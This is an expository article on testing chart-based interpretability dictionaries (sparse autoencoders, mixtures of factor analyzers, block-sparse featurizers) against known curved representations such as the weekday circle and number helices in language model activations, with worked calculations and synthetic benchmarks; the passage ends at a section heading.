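# Known curved representations as tests for chart-based dictionaries

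## Curved representations, charts and the need for a known answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at one layer for one position in the text is an *activation*. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 768-dimensional space.

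Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks store and how they use it, study where a network's activations lie as points in space. For some quantities, the points follow a curve. Days and months lie on a circle, numbers on a helix, and positions in a text on a longer winding path. A curve counts as known when somebody has documented its shape independently of the method being tested. Known curves are useful for testing chart-based dictionaries, which are learned sets of small local coordinate systems, or charts. Such a dictionary describes an activation by which charts apply to it and where it lies in each. The open question is whether the charts fit together into the right object, which is hard to judge without knowing what that object is.

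### Seven days in a ring

The days of the week are the standard example of a known curved representation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a plane in GPT-2 small's layer 7 activation space where the days lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show a similar cycle at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*.

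A ring fits awkwardly with the usual account of activations, the *linear representation hypothesis*. On this account, each concept has a direction in activation space, and the network encodes how strongly the concept is present by how far the activation extends along that direction. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues claimed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that one might want to read off an activation or change in it. By the survey's count, the number of papers using the phrase grew from 5 by the end of 2022 to 612 by December 2025.

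Whether the ring of weekdays contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims, that every representation lies along a line and that an activation is a sum of a few such representations from a very large set. The ring contradicts the first claim but not the second. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are, and they list circular weekdays and spiralling numbers among the counterexamples to the strong version. Engels and colleagues point out that the ring is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

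Calling the ring two features, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, does not save the strong version, because the two positions constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the horizontal position is 0.6, the vertical position must be 0.8 or −0.8. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible when no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They treat the ring as one irreducible two-dimensional feature.

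### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers mostly look for directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a model that rebuilds each activation from a few single directions chosen from a large learned set. It takes an activation x and computes a list of coefficients f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then forms a reconstruction x̂ by adding up the learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

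‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, for example as the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how strongly that use is penalized. There are usually many more directions than dimensions, but the penalty keeps most coefficients at zero for any one activation. A direction together with its coefficient is called a latent.

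This procedure assumes the linear picture, so it is not obvious how it should represent a ring. Two directions are enough to span the ring's plane, but then both have to be active at almost every point. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity term penalizes this solution, and that the autoencoder will more likely learn many directions within the plane. They used this in their search, grouping latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together, and found the ring in GPT-2 this way.

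### One coordinate in several dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a curved object is often confused with the dimension of its span. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the object. The *span* is the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole object. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle t fixes the point (cos t, sin t), but its span is a plane, which has two dimensions. A simple helix is the set of points (cos t, sin t, ct), where c sets how fast it climbs. It also needs only one coordinate, but its span has three dimensions. A helix that combines several periods has a span with even more dimensions, while its intrinsic dimension is still one.

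Bhalla and colleagues write a point on a curved feature as γ(θ)V + b, where θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, γ bends them into a curve, V is a set of perpendicular axes for the span, and b shifts the result. This form separates the number of intrinsic coordinates from the size of the span, which they call the ambient dimension.

Finding the plane that contains the weekday ring identifies which directions matter, but it doesn't locate the ring, because the plane also includes the ring's centre and everything outside it, where there may be no days. A method that keeps only two of a helix's three dimensions can also project it along its axis, so that points one full turn apart coincide and the helix looks like a circle.

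### Charts and the way they overlap

A *chart* is a coordinate system for one region of a curve or surface. In the strict mathematical sense, it matches the region's points one-to-one with the points of an open piece of flat space, and nearby points stay nearby in both directions. An *atlas* is a set of overlapping charts that cover the whole curve or surface. Where two charts overlap, a *transition map* converts a point's coordinates in one chart into its coordinates in the other.

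Three arcs of 160 degrees, centred at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, cover a circle. Each arc has its own coordinate, which runs from −80 to 80 degrees, with zero at the centre. Neighbouring arcs overlap by 40 degrees. The point at 60 degrees has coordinate 60 in the first arc and −60 in the second, and the transition map throughout this overlap subtracts 120. The same map leads from the second arc to the third, and from the third back to the first. Together the three transitions subtract 360 degrees, one full turn, which is how the atlas encodes that the curve closes. Without the overlap between the third arc and the first, the same arcs would describe a bent line with two ends.

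No single interval can serve as a chart for the whole circle. If the circle is cut at some point and laid out from 0 to 360, neighbouring points on either side of the cut end up at opposite ends. Joining the ends again gives one point two coordinates. No other choice of interval coordinate avoids the problem, because removing a point from an open interval leaves two pieces, while removing a point from a circle leaves one, and a chart would have to preserve the number of pieces. Any single linear scale for the days of the week must therefore break the sequence somewhere, such as between Sunday and Monday.

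Machine learning now uses the same vocabulary. In *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026) train several encoder–decoder pairs on image data and treat each pair as a chart, because a single chart cannot cover every shape without tearing or distortion. Their model assigns each data point to a chart. They note that this does not yet make an atlas, because the assignment only partitions the data and a partition has no overlaps. After training, they therefore construct overlaps where a point could equally be assigned to either of two charts, and fit transition maps there. Similarly, a dictionary that sorts activations into local regions may cover a circle and still contain no information about which region comes next. The charts in such dictionaries are usually simpler than an encoder–decoder pair. They are often just a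 centre and a few directions, and a flat piece of that sort can only approximate a curved arc.

Mathematicians call a space that has a chart around every point a manifold, subject to some further technical conditions. A circle is a manifold, but a figure-eight is not, because it looks like a plus sign at the crossing and no interval fits there. Papers on neural networks use the word more loosely. Bhalla and colleagues admit in a footnote that their use of it is partly convention and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they take the strict definition as a working assumption. A paper that refers to the weekday manifold has therefore not necessarily shown that the activations fill a continuous curve.

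### Why a low error is not enough

Real activations don't come with labels for their true parts, so nobody can look up how many features contributed to a given activation in Llama or which curves they lay along. We can always compute the reconstruction error, but it is no substitute for that information.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle, with nothing else in the data. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a shorter arc of the circle, and the loss fell slightly as a result. The largest SAE has the lowest loss, but it represents the circle as a list of 24 arcs, and neither the list nor the loss shows that the arcs belong to one circle.

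In larger dictionaries, a curve may also take up latents that other features need. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which extra latents keep lowering the loss on one very common curve, while every other feature needs just one latent. A simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because most of the other latents went to the curve. They leave open whether this happens in real models. When they also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, which may be closer to what networks do, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss soon stopped improving.

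Reconstruction error can be a poor guide to recovery even when the true features are directions rather than curves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three common types of SAE, given the right number of latents and the right sparsity, explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary when all features fired equally often. A fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them in the same setting. The failure was therefore avoidable, but identifying which methods had failed required knowing the true directions.

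Bhalla and colleagues argue, however, that an SAE with good reconstruction must have preserved the geometry somewhere in its coefficients, so a mismatch between straight directions and curved features does not by itself show that the method fails. But the geometry may not be in a usable form. They find that low error alone does not guarantee a coherent result, so coherence must be measured separately, against an answer obtained by other means.

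### Where a known answer comes from

The safest way to get a known answer is to build the data. An experimenter chooses some circles, helices and other shapes, places each in its own subspace, adds a few of them together at a time and gives the sums to the dictionary. The experimenter then knows every true curve, span and mixture. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that an SAE's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models of this kind, and uses them to check whether the commonly used indirect scores track that quality at all. But success on synthetic data holds only for the generator that produced it. Shi and colleagues note that extending the conclusion to a trained network requires checking how that network's own features behave, which nobody knows. A generator can also favour a method by construction, for instance by making every feature a straight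 direction.

Small networks that learn a single task are more realistic than artificial data, and researchers can work out from the weights what they do. The main example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Engels and colleagues recount that networks which learn to generalise on this task place the numbers on circles, and that later work reconstructed how they combine two circles into an answer. Researchers can trace how such a network uses the circle in its computation, which is stronger evidence than a round shape in a plot. They are still somewhat less certain than with artificial data, because they have to infer what the network does from its trained weights. A network trained only on clock arithmetic may also store things differently from one trained on a large part of the internet.

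Networks trained on transcripts of board games provide only part of a known answer. The rules determine which piece stands on which square, so there is a correct list of properties to recover. Shi and colleagues cite a chess study in which the best dictionaries scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.98 for linear classifiers trained with the correct boards as labels. But the rules of chess don't determine what shape these properties should take in activation space, so the study cannot show whether a dictionary has reassembled a curve.

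The last source of known answers is measurement in large language models, which is the most realistic source but also the least certain. Researchers collect activations for known inputs and plot them. They may then intervene by changing an activation inside the running model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The weekday ring is an example, though how much of it has been observed is now disputed. In one common procedure, researchers average the activations for each day and draw a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting points, so the curve between any two days is interpolated. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that the days behave more like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. If they are right, a dictionary that returns seven unconnected pieces is more accurate than one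 that returns an unbroken ring, but it would score worse if the smooth curve were taken as the answer.

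## How flat charts cover a curve

A short arc of a circle is almost straight, so a line segment can stay close to all of it. With enough segments, every point on the circle is close to one. Chart-based dictionaries cover activations in the same way, using flat pieces of one or more dimensions. The number of dimensions in each piece affects what such a dictionary can show on a known curve, because a piece with enough dimensions can contain the whole curve. It also matters whether one piece accounts for the entire activation or several pieces add up to it.

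### The mixture of factor analyzers

The *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA) is a 1990s statistical model that closely resembles a set of local charts. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits it to activations from two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The model covers activation space with K Gaussian regions, each a cloud of points that is densest in the middle and thins out along a bell curve in every direction. Region k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k, whose R columns are the directions in which the cloud extends furthest. The number R is the *rank* of the chart.

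MFA treats every activation x as the outcome of a random procedure. The procedure picks region k with probability p_k, draws R coordinates z from a standard bell curve, and sets

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where ε is noise with its own variance in each dimension of activation space. All regions share these variances, which make up the diagonal matrix Ψ. The centre and the directions form the chart, and z is a position in it. The low rank keeps the model affordable. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a Gaussian that could extend freely in any direction would need about 8.4 million numbers to describe its shape. Ten directions need 40,960.

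Describing a given activation means running this procedure backwards. Bayes' rule gives the probability that region k produced x:

r_k(x) = p_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j p_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

Here N is the Gaussian density and C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ describes the region's shape. Statisticians call r_k(x) the *responsibility* of region k for x, and the responsibilities of all regions for x add up to one. A region has high responsibility for x if x lies near the region's centre or further out along one of its long directions.

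The next step is to find where x lies within each region. The best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

The formula is easier to follow with a single direction. If that direction has length w and the noise has variance ψ, a displacement u along it gives the coordinate wu/(w² + ψ), and the chart rebuilds the displacement as w²/(w² + ψ) times u. For a region three times as wide as the noise, this is 90 per cent of u, and the model puts the rest down to noise. The rebuilt activation combines the regions' answers, weighted by responsibility:

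x̂ = Σ_k r_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models, on two layers of each language model, with K set to 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000. They fixed R at 10 as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping the training feasible. They trained each model on 100 million activations, using gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They initialised the directions randomly and the centres by running K-means on a sample of 4 million activations. K-means alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

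K-means initialization divides points by distance alone, so a curve that is large compared with the rest of the data is already cut into pieces when training starts. The training objective has no term for how one piece continues into the next.

The directions within a chart are also partly arbitrary, because W_k Q gives the same cloud as W_k for any rotation or reflection Q. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace that the directions span as the meaningful unit. On a circle, the coordinate may run clockwise in one chart and anticlockwise in its neighbour. The centre is not arbitrary, because it is a definite point in activation space. Accordingly, when Shafran and colleagues intervene on a model, they either move an activation part of the way towards a centre or add a displacement along the directions from wherever the activation is.

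### Straight pieces around a circle

A circle shows that reconstruction error depends little on any connection between charts. Suppose noiseless points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and K charts divide the circle into equal arcs. Each chart has a centre and one direction, so its rank is 1.

Each arc extends by an angle α = π/K on either side of its midpoint. If we place the midpoint at angle zero, the arc consists of the points (cos θ, sin θ) with θ between −α and α. Averaging over the arc gives

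mean of cos θ = sin α / α

mean of cos² θ = 1/2 + sin(2α)/(4α)

mean of sin θ = 0

mean of sin² θ = 1/2 − sin(2α)/(4α)

The best centre is the mean point (sin α/α, 0), a little inside the circle. With two or more arcs, the points vary more along the tangent than towards the middle of the circle, so the best single direction is the tangent. The chart then reproduces sin θ exactly and replaces cos θ by its mean. The average squared error is the variance of cos θ:

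1/2 + sin(2α)/(4α) − (sin α/α)²

The total variance of the circle is 1, so this expression is also the share of variance that the charts leave unexplained. The formula still holds for a single chart, which is a diameter and explains half the variance.

| Charts | Width of each arc | Unexplained, centre only | Unexplained, centre and one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 180° | 59.5% | 9.5% |
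| 3 | 120° | 31.6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 90° | 18.9% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 51.4° | 6.5% | 0.09% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each chart a direction as well as a centre. For short arcs, the error with a centre alone is about α²/3, so doubling the number of charts divides it by four. Adding a direction reduces the error to about α⁴/45, so doubling the number divides it by sixteen. A dictionary that uses one direction through the origin for each arc, as a sparse autoencoder would if it could activate only one latent at a time, has about the same error as the centres alone. With seven directions, its error is 6.4 per cent.

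Four charts thus explain more than 99 per cent of the variance, but nothing has yet linked them. The error at each point depends only on the chart that covers it. We can renumber seven charts in 5,040 ways and reverse their coordinates in 128 ways, and all 645,120 combinations have exactly the same error. If we cut the circle into the arcs that the seven charts cover and scattered those arcs across activation space, seven suitably placed charts would fit them with the same squared error.

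The rebuilt outline doesn't quite close either. Where two of the seven arcs meet, their charts place the shared endpoint about 0.06 apart. This gap adds almost nothing to the average error. Noise would make the remaining imperfections even harder to detect, because a noise variance of 1 per cent exceeds the error of four charts.

MFA retains some information about which charts are neighbours. Its regions overlap, so two of them may have substantial responsibility for a point near a boundary. All charts lie in the same activation space, so we can also rebuild a point from one chart and compute its coordinates in another, which gives a rough transition map. But training doesn't compute these maps or check that they lead once around the circle and back, so a separate test has to do both after the fit.

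Surfaces need many more pieces than curves. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that the number of directions needed in a dictionary of single directions grows exponentially with a feature's intrinsic dimension when that dimension is two or more. Circles and helices have intrinsic dimension one, so they are a mild test of how many pieces a method needs.

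### When one chart holds the whole curve

A single chart with two perpendicular directions, centred on the middle of the circle, reproduces every point on the circle exactly, so there are no charts to join. One chart can reproduce any curve exactly, however much the curve winds, once the chart's rank reaches the dimension of the curve's span.

The numbers for a helix are larger. Suppose that a network stores a number a through a straight component and four periodic ones:

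(a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

This list has nine entries, so the helix spans at most nine dimensions if the network maps them linearly into activation space. When one of the periods is 2 and a takes only whole-number values, it spans at most eight, because sin(πa) is then always zero while cos(πa) alternates between 1 and −1.

Shafran and colleagues therefore chose a rank, 10, that is eight more than the number of dimensions a circle spans and at least one more than the number such a helix spans. A single chart could in principle contain either curve. If a rank-10 MFA reconstructs the numbers from 0 to 99 perfectly, it could be using a hundred local charts, a few long ones, or a single chart that contains the whole helix in nine dimensions.

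Bhalla and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder captures a curve when one small, fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on it. They consider a curve that spans k dimensions and a dictionary in which exactly k directions span the same space. They prove that if every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1), low reconstruction error ensures capture for an idealized decoder, though a trained encoder may fall short of it. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/17 for a nine-dimensional helix. Twenty-four directions spaced evenly around a circle's plane far exceed the limit for a circle, since neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97.

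A fitted model may divide a curve among several charts even when one chart could hold it. MFA maximizes probability rather than reconstruction, and one broad Gaussian over a circle wastes probability on the empty middle. On the noiseless circle, the geometric mean of the density at the points is more than nine times as high with seven narrow Gaussians as with one broad Gaussian. Maximizing probability thus favours division even when the rank doesn't require it. The extent of the division depends on the number of regions and on what else in the data they must cover. Shafran and colleagues found that in Gemma a larger K shifted the regions towards narrow ones, each concentrated on a particular word or pattern, whereas in Llama most regions remained broad even at a K of 32,000.

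Several regions on one curve do not prove that the charts are local. With rank 10, each region may contain the curve's complete span and differ from its neighbours only in its centre and in how far it extends along each direction. A test of whether a dictionary can join pieces must therefore cap the rank below the dimension of the span, so that no single chart can contain the whole curve. The cleanest choice is the curve's intrinsic dimension, which is one.

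A chart of intermediate rank could cover the whole curve but capture only some of its components. For example, a rank-2 chart on the number helix could use both of its directions for the circle of one period. It would then represent that circle for all numbers and omit the rest of the helix's structure.

### Blocks chosen by their size

Instead of avoiding charts that are large enough for a whole curve, a *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) seeks them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose three versions and apply them to vision models. The dictionary consists of G blocks, each of which is a small set of b directions. If the rows of D_g are the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coefficients, the rebuilt activation is

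x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where all but a few of the lists z_g are zero. A block size of b = 1 gives back a dictionary of single directions.

A BSF selects blocks by the length, or norm, of their coefficient lists. Two of the versions keep a fixed number of blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero. The third, which Fel and colleagues call the Group Lasso BSF, shrinks every list by the factor

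max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0)

so that blocks with a norm below the threshold θ vanish. With θ = 1, the list (−3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (−2.4, 3.2). Both numbers shrink in proportion, so the block still indicates the same angle on a circle. An ordinary ReLU applied to each number would turn (−3, 4) into (0, 4) and move the point 37 degrees around the circle. It would also confine the block to a quarter of its plane.

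The norm is the right quantity because the axes inside a block are as arbitrary as those of an MFA chart. Rotating a block's directions and applying the matching rotation to its coefficients changes the individual coefficients, but not their norm or what the block contributes.

Fel and colleagues also derive the selection of whole blocks from a model of the data. Suppose that each block is active with probability p, that an active block's coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the noise has variance σ². The most probable coefficients are then those that minimize

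½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p)

The penalty adds a fixed amount for each active block, regardless of the position inside it. A circle in a two-dimensional block therefore incurs a penalty of one unit, and there is no longer a penalty on single directions to favour cutting it into arcs. Finding the exact minimum is intractable for large dictionaries, so all three versions approximate it.

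In the Grassmannian BSF, the directions within each block are perpendicular and have length 1. The coefficients are the projections of the activation onto these directions, multiplied by one scaling factor that all blocks share. The norm of a block's coefficients then measures how much of the activation lies in the block's subspace. Gradient steps gradually distort the right angles, so training restores them every 20 steps. The other two versions learn a separate encoder and don't require perpendicular directions.

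To see what shape a block holds, Fel and colleagues collect its contributions over many inputs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the points vary most. For an evenly covered circle, the variance is the same along both axes, so the analysis cannot determine their orientation. The angle around the circle is therefore known only up to a constant shift and a possible reversal, neither of which changes which points are neighbours.

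Fel and colleagues call a perpendicular block a chart, but unlike the local charts of an atlas, a single two-dimensional block can hold a whole circle without dividing it into regions. In one of their examples, a 16-dimensional block holds the full range of orientations of curved lines in InceptionV1, a vision network. A block also has no centre of its own, and its subspace passes through the origin. If a circle lies in a plane that misses the origin, its block needs three directions, while an MFA chart needs only two.

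Francel proposed a related method, SMixAE, in 2026 for finding curved representations in language models. As Fel and colleagues describe it, an affine map first projects the activation, and a LeakyReLU then shrinks negative values without setting them to zero. The result goes to parallel experts, each of which compresses its share to a few coordinates. SMixAE compares the norms of these coordinate vectors across a batch of activations and keeps the vectors with the largest norms, so the number of active experts can vary between activations. Two matrices, one specific to each expert and one shared by all, map the coordinates back to activation space.

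Each expert therefore acts as a block. Fel and colleagues object to two details: the uneven treatment of positive and negative values and the selection across a batch. When they replaced these with signed coefficients and a separate selection for each activation, SMixAE recovered synthetic curves better.

### Choosing one component or adding several

MFA and BSF both use low-dimensional subspaces, but MFA assumes that one component produced the whole activation (a *mixture*), while BSF assumes that several components contributed to it at once (a *sum*). For example, the mixture-like model in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) has 64 features, which learned whole digits such as round zeros and slanted ones. These features compete to explain an image, whereas the strokes in a dictionary of parts would combine to form one.

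Bhalla and colleagues confusingly call their model an "additive mixture of manifolds", although it is a sum. The network adds one point from each of a few curves or surfaces out of a large set. If all of these are straight rays, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. According to Fel and colleagues, MFA is also a special case, in which exactly one component is active at a time.

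The responsibilities in MFA may look like a way around this restriction, since several of them can be positive at once. But they express uncertainty about which region produced the point, and they add up to one. Suppose that an activation is a + b, where a lies on a unit circle for the weekday, b lies on a unit circle for the month, and the two circles occupy perpendicular planes around the origin. If MFA has one region for each plane, the first can at best rebuild a and the second b. The combined answer is

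r·a + (1 − r)·b

The squared error is (1 − r)² + r², which is smallest at r = ½, where it is still 0.5, a quarter of the activation's squared length. Recovering the sum would take a weight of 1 on both parts.

Fel and colleagues say that, geometrically, a weighted average stays within the hull of its parts and a sum extends beyond it. This argument needs some care, because a plane has no edge and an average can therefore still equal the sum, as the average of 2a and 2b equals a + b. MFA cannot use this, because each region computes its coordinates from its own projection of the activation, so the weekday region returns something close to a and never 2a.

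MFA can still reconstruct sums if its regions stand for combinations, such as Mondays in March, but this can take many regions. Two circles, each divided into seven arcs, need 49 regions, and four such circles need 2,401. If a network has 128 features and uses any four at a time, there are more than 10 million possible sets of four, even before any curve is divided into arcs. The largest MFA that Shafran and colleagues trained had 32,000 regions.

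A higher rank reduces the number of regions but doesn't separate the curves. In the weekday and month example, one region of rank 4 contains both planes and reconstructs every sum exactly. The sums form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, but the chart doesn't identify the weekday and month as separate circles.

A BSF can give each circle its own block and activate both. If the blocks' subspaces overlap little, the two contributions can then be separated. But capping the rank of each block isn't enough to force a BSF to use local pieces, because two one-dimensional blocks, active together, span the plane of a circle as well as one two-dimensional block does. An experimenter also has to limit the number of active blocks per curve.

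The subspaces MFA learns may be useful even where its mixture assumption is wrong. In an experiment on synthetic sums, Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces from a fitted MFA but discarded the responsibilities. They selected several well-fitting subspaces for each activation and solved for all their coordinates together, which recovered the individual curves much better. They present this only as a heuristic, because it abandons the probability model that produced the subspaces.

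It is also uncertain whether sums are the right model for language models. Bhalla et al. and Fel et al. both treat the sum of curves as a hypothesis, and Fel et al. suspect that block sparsity, applied directly to language, would also fit the data poorly, but in a different way. A sum is still the more plausible starting point for most known curves, since the activation at the word "Monday" presumably also carries information about the rest of the sentence.

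How much this matters in a test depends on how the experimenter collects the activations. Bhalla and colleagues use template sentences in which little changes except the quantity of interest, such as the weekday or temperature. The rest of the activation stays nearly constant, so an MFA centre can absorb it and a mixture is a reasonable description. In ordinary text the rest varies too, and K-means will divide the data along whatever varies most. If the weekday accounts for 1 per cent of the variance there, a dictionary that misses the circle completely can still explain 99 per cent, and replacing one straight chart with seven raises the explained variance by only half a percentage point.

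## Tests on synthetic mixtures of curves

Tests on activations that experimenters build themselves range from a single circle to sums drawn from 128 objects.

### A single circle

The simplest data set is the lone circle of Michaud and colleagues, on which sparse autoencoders with more latents used shorter arcs and reached a slightly lower loss. A short calculation shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose that n directions lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and that the autoencoder rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. Averaged around the circle, the two coefficients add up to

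tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so adding directions only lowers the sparsity penalty, and the gain is small. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, even an unlimited number of directions would lower the loss by less than 0.03 compared with four, on a circle whose total variance is 1.

A small gain can still matter if the circle is very common. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with frequency p_i and has n_i latents, the expected loss is

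Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

where L_i is the loss on that feature alone. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second, whereas a curve may go on absorbing latents. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features discovered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). They used α = 0.5 in their simulation and measured a β of roughly 0.05 on spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. With these values, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

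Varying the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2 stopped the tiling, and the loss levelled off once there were about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think these latents form a set of axes, with two latents per axis because coefficients cannot be negative.

The encoder is the likely explanation. A latent fires when the activation extends far enough along some direction. To fire on only 30 degrees of a circle of radius 1, it needs a threshold of 0.97. With that threshold, it does not fire at all at radius 0.9 and fires on 122 degrees at radius 2, so it no longer marks a fixed arc. If features in trained networks vary in strength, as Michaud and colleagues think is realistic, tiling may be less of a problem than a circle of fixed radius suggests.

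### Forty-eight objects, four at a time

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of sums to test whether a dictionary can separate a curve from whatever else the activation contains, which a lone circle can't test. The sums draw on eight types of shape: circles, helices, line segments, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, flat disks and Swiss rolls, which are sheets rolled into a spiral. Each type comes in six variants, which makes 48 objects. Their spans range from one dimension for a segment to four for a torus.

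They centred every object on the origin and scaled it to the same average size so that larger objects wouldn't dominate the loss. The six circles start with radii from 0.5 to 3, but after rescaling they all have radius 1 and differ only in the plane they occupy. The same is true of the spheres, disks and segments, so the 48 objects have at most 28 distinct shapes.

They then placed each object in its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make each activation, they picked four objects at random, drew a random point on each, and added the four points together with a little noise. They generated 2 million of these sums for training and another million for evaluation.

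The spans of the 48 objects add up to 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available. Bhalla and colleagues use "superposition" for cases where the spans of all the objects together need more dimensions than the space has, so these mixtures don't meet their definition. Randomly chosen subspaces aren't perpendicular, so the objects interfere somewhat, but none is forced to share directions with the others.

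They fitted TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. Each autoencoder had 512 latents, and they tried nine values of k from 3 to 25.

Their main score, *restricted R²*, measures how well a few latents rebuild one object out of the sum. To compute it for a particular circle, they encode the evaluation data and keep the samples that contain this circle. They then pick n of the dictionary's directions one by one, each time taking the direction that explains most of what remains of the circle's true contributions. Finally, they set all other coefficients to zero, decode, and compare the result m̂ with the true contribution m:

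R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average true contribution. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The directions are chosen with knowledge of the answer, but the coefficients are those that the autoencoder produced from the whole sum. A high score therefore requires both suitable directions and an encoder that uses them correctly while three other objects are present. If the score is close to 1 when n equals the dimension of the span, a small fixed group of directions has *captured* the object.

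This standard cannot be met for a centred circle. The largest few of 512 coefficients are almost always positive, and positive combinations of two directions cover less than half of a plane, so even the best pair leaves at least a quarter of the circle's variance unexplained. Four directions, two for each axis, avoid the problem, and Bhalla and colleagues report scores for up to two more directions than the span has dimensions.

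Restricted R² was highest near k = 4 and fell on either side, though k = 3 was the only smaller value tested. The best value equals the number of objects in each sum, which is odd. The objects span 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten coefficients, but k = 4 gives the autoencoder only one latent per object. The best of the tested settings therefore need not be a good one.

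### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder that fails to capture a curve can still reconstruct it in one of two ways. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, so the latents fire one after another along it. In *dilution*, several latents fire at every point and the active set changes gradually along the curve, so the autoencoder uses many overlapping latents where a few would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues call both tiling.

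They use two measurements to distinguish the cases. The *support size* is the number of latents that fire on at least a tenth of an object's points, after they discard each latent's weakest activations. The *receptive field spread* is the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points of the object. They take the median spread over the latents in the support. On a circle, a latent that fires on a 30-degree arc has a spread of 0.14, and one that fires on half the circle has a spread of 0.73. Capture should give a small support and a large spread, while shattering should give the opposite.

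With the cut-off at a tenth, a latent that covers less than 36 degrees of a circle doesn't count towards the support, so the measurement would miss the finest shattering.

As k rose, the autoencoders passed through three regimes, which Bhalla and colleagues identify as shattering, capture and dilution. The first label fits loosely, because at low k they describe latents that unrelated objects share, whereas they formally define shattering as each latent keeping to its own stretch of one curve. Their description of high k, where many redundant latents fire at each point and lose their specificity, matches the definition better.

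### Grouping latents by when they fire

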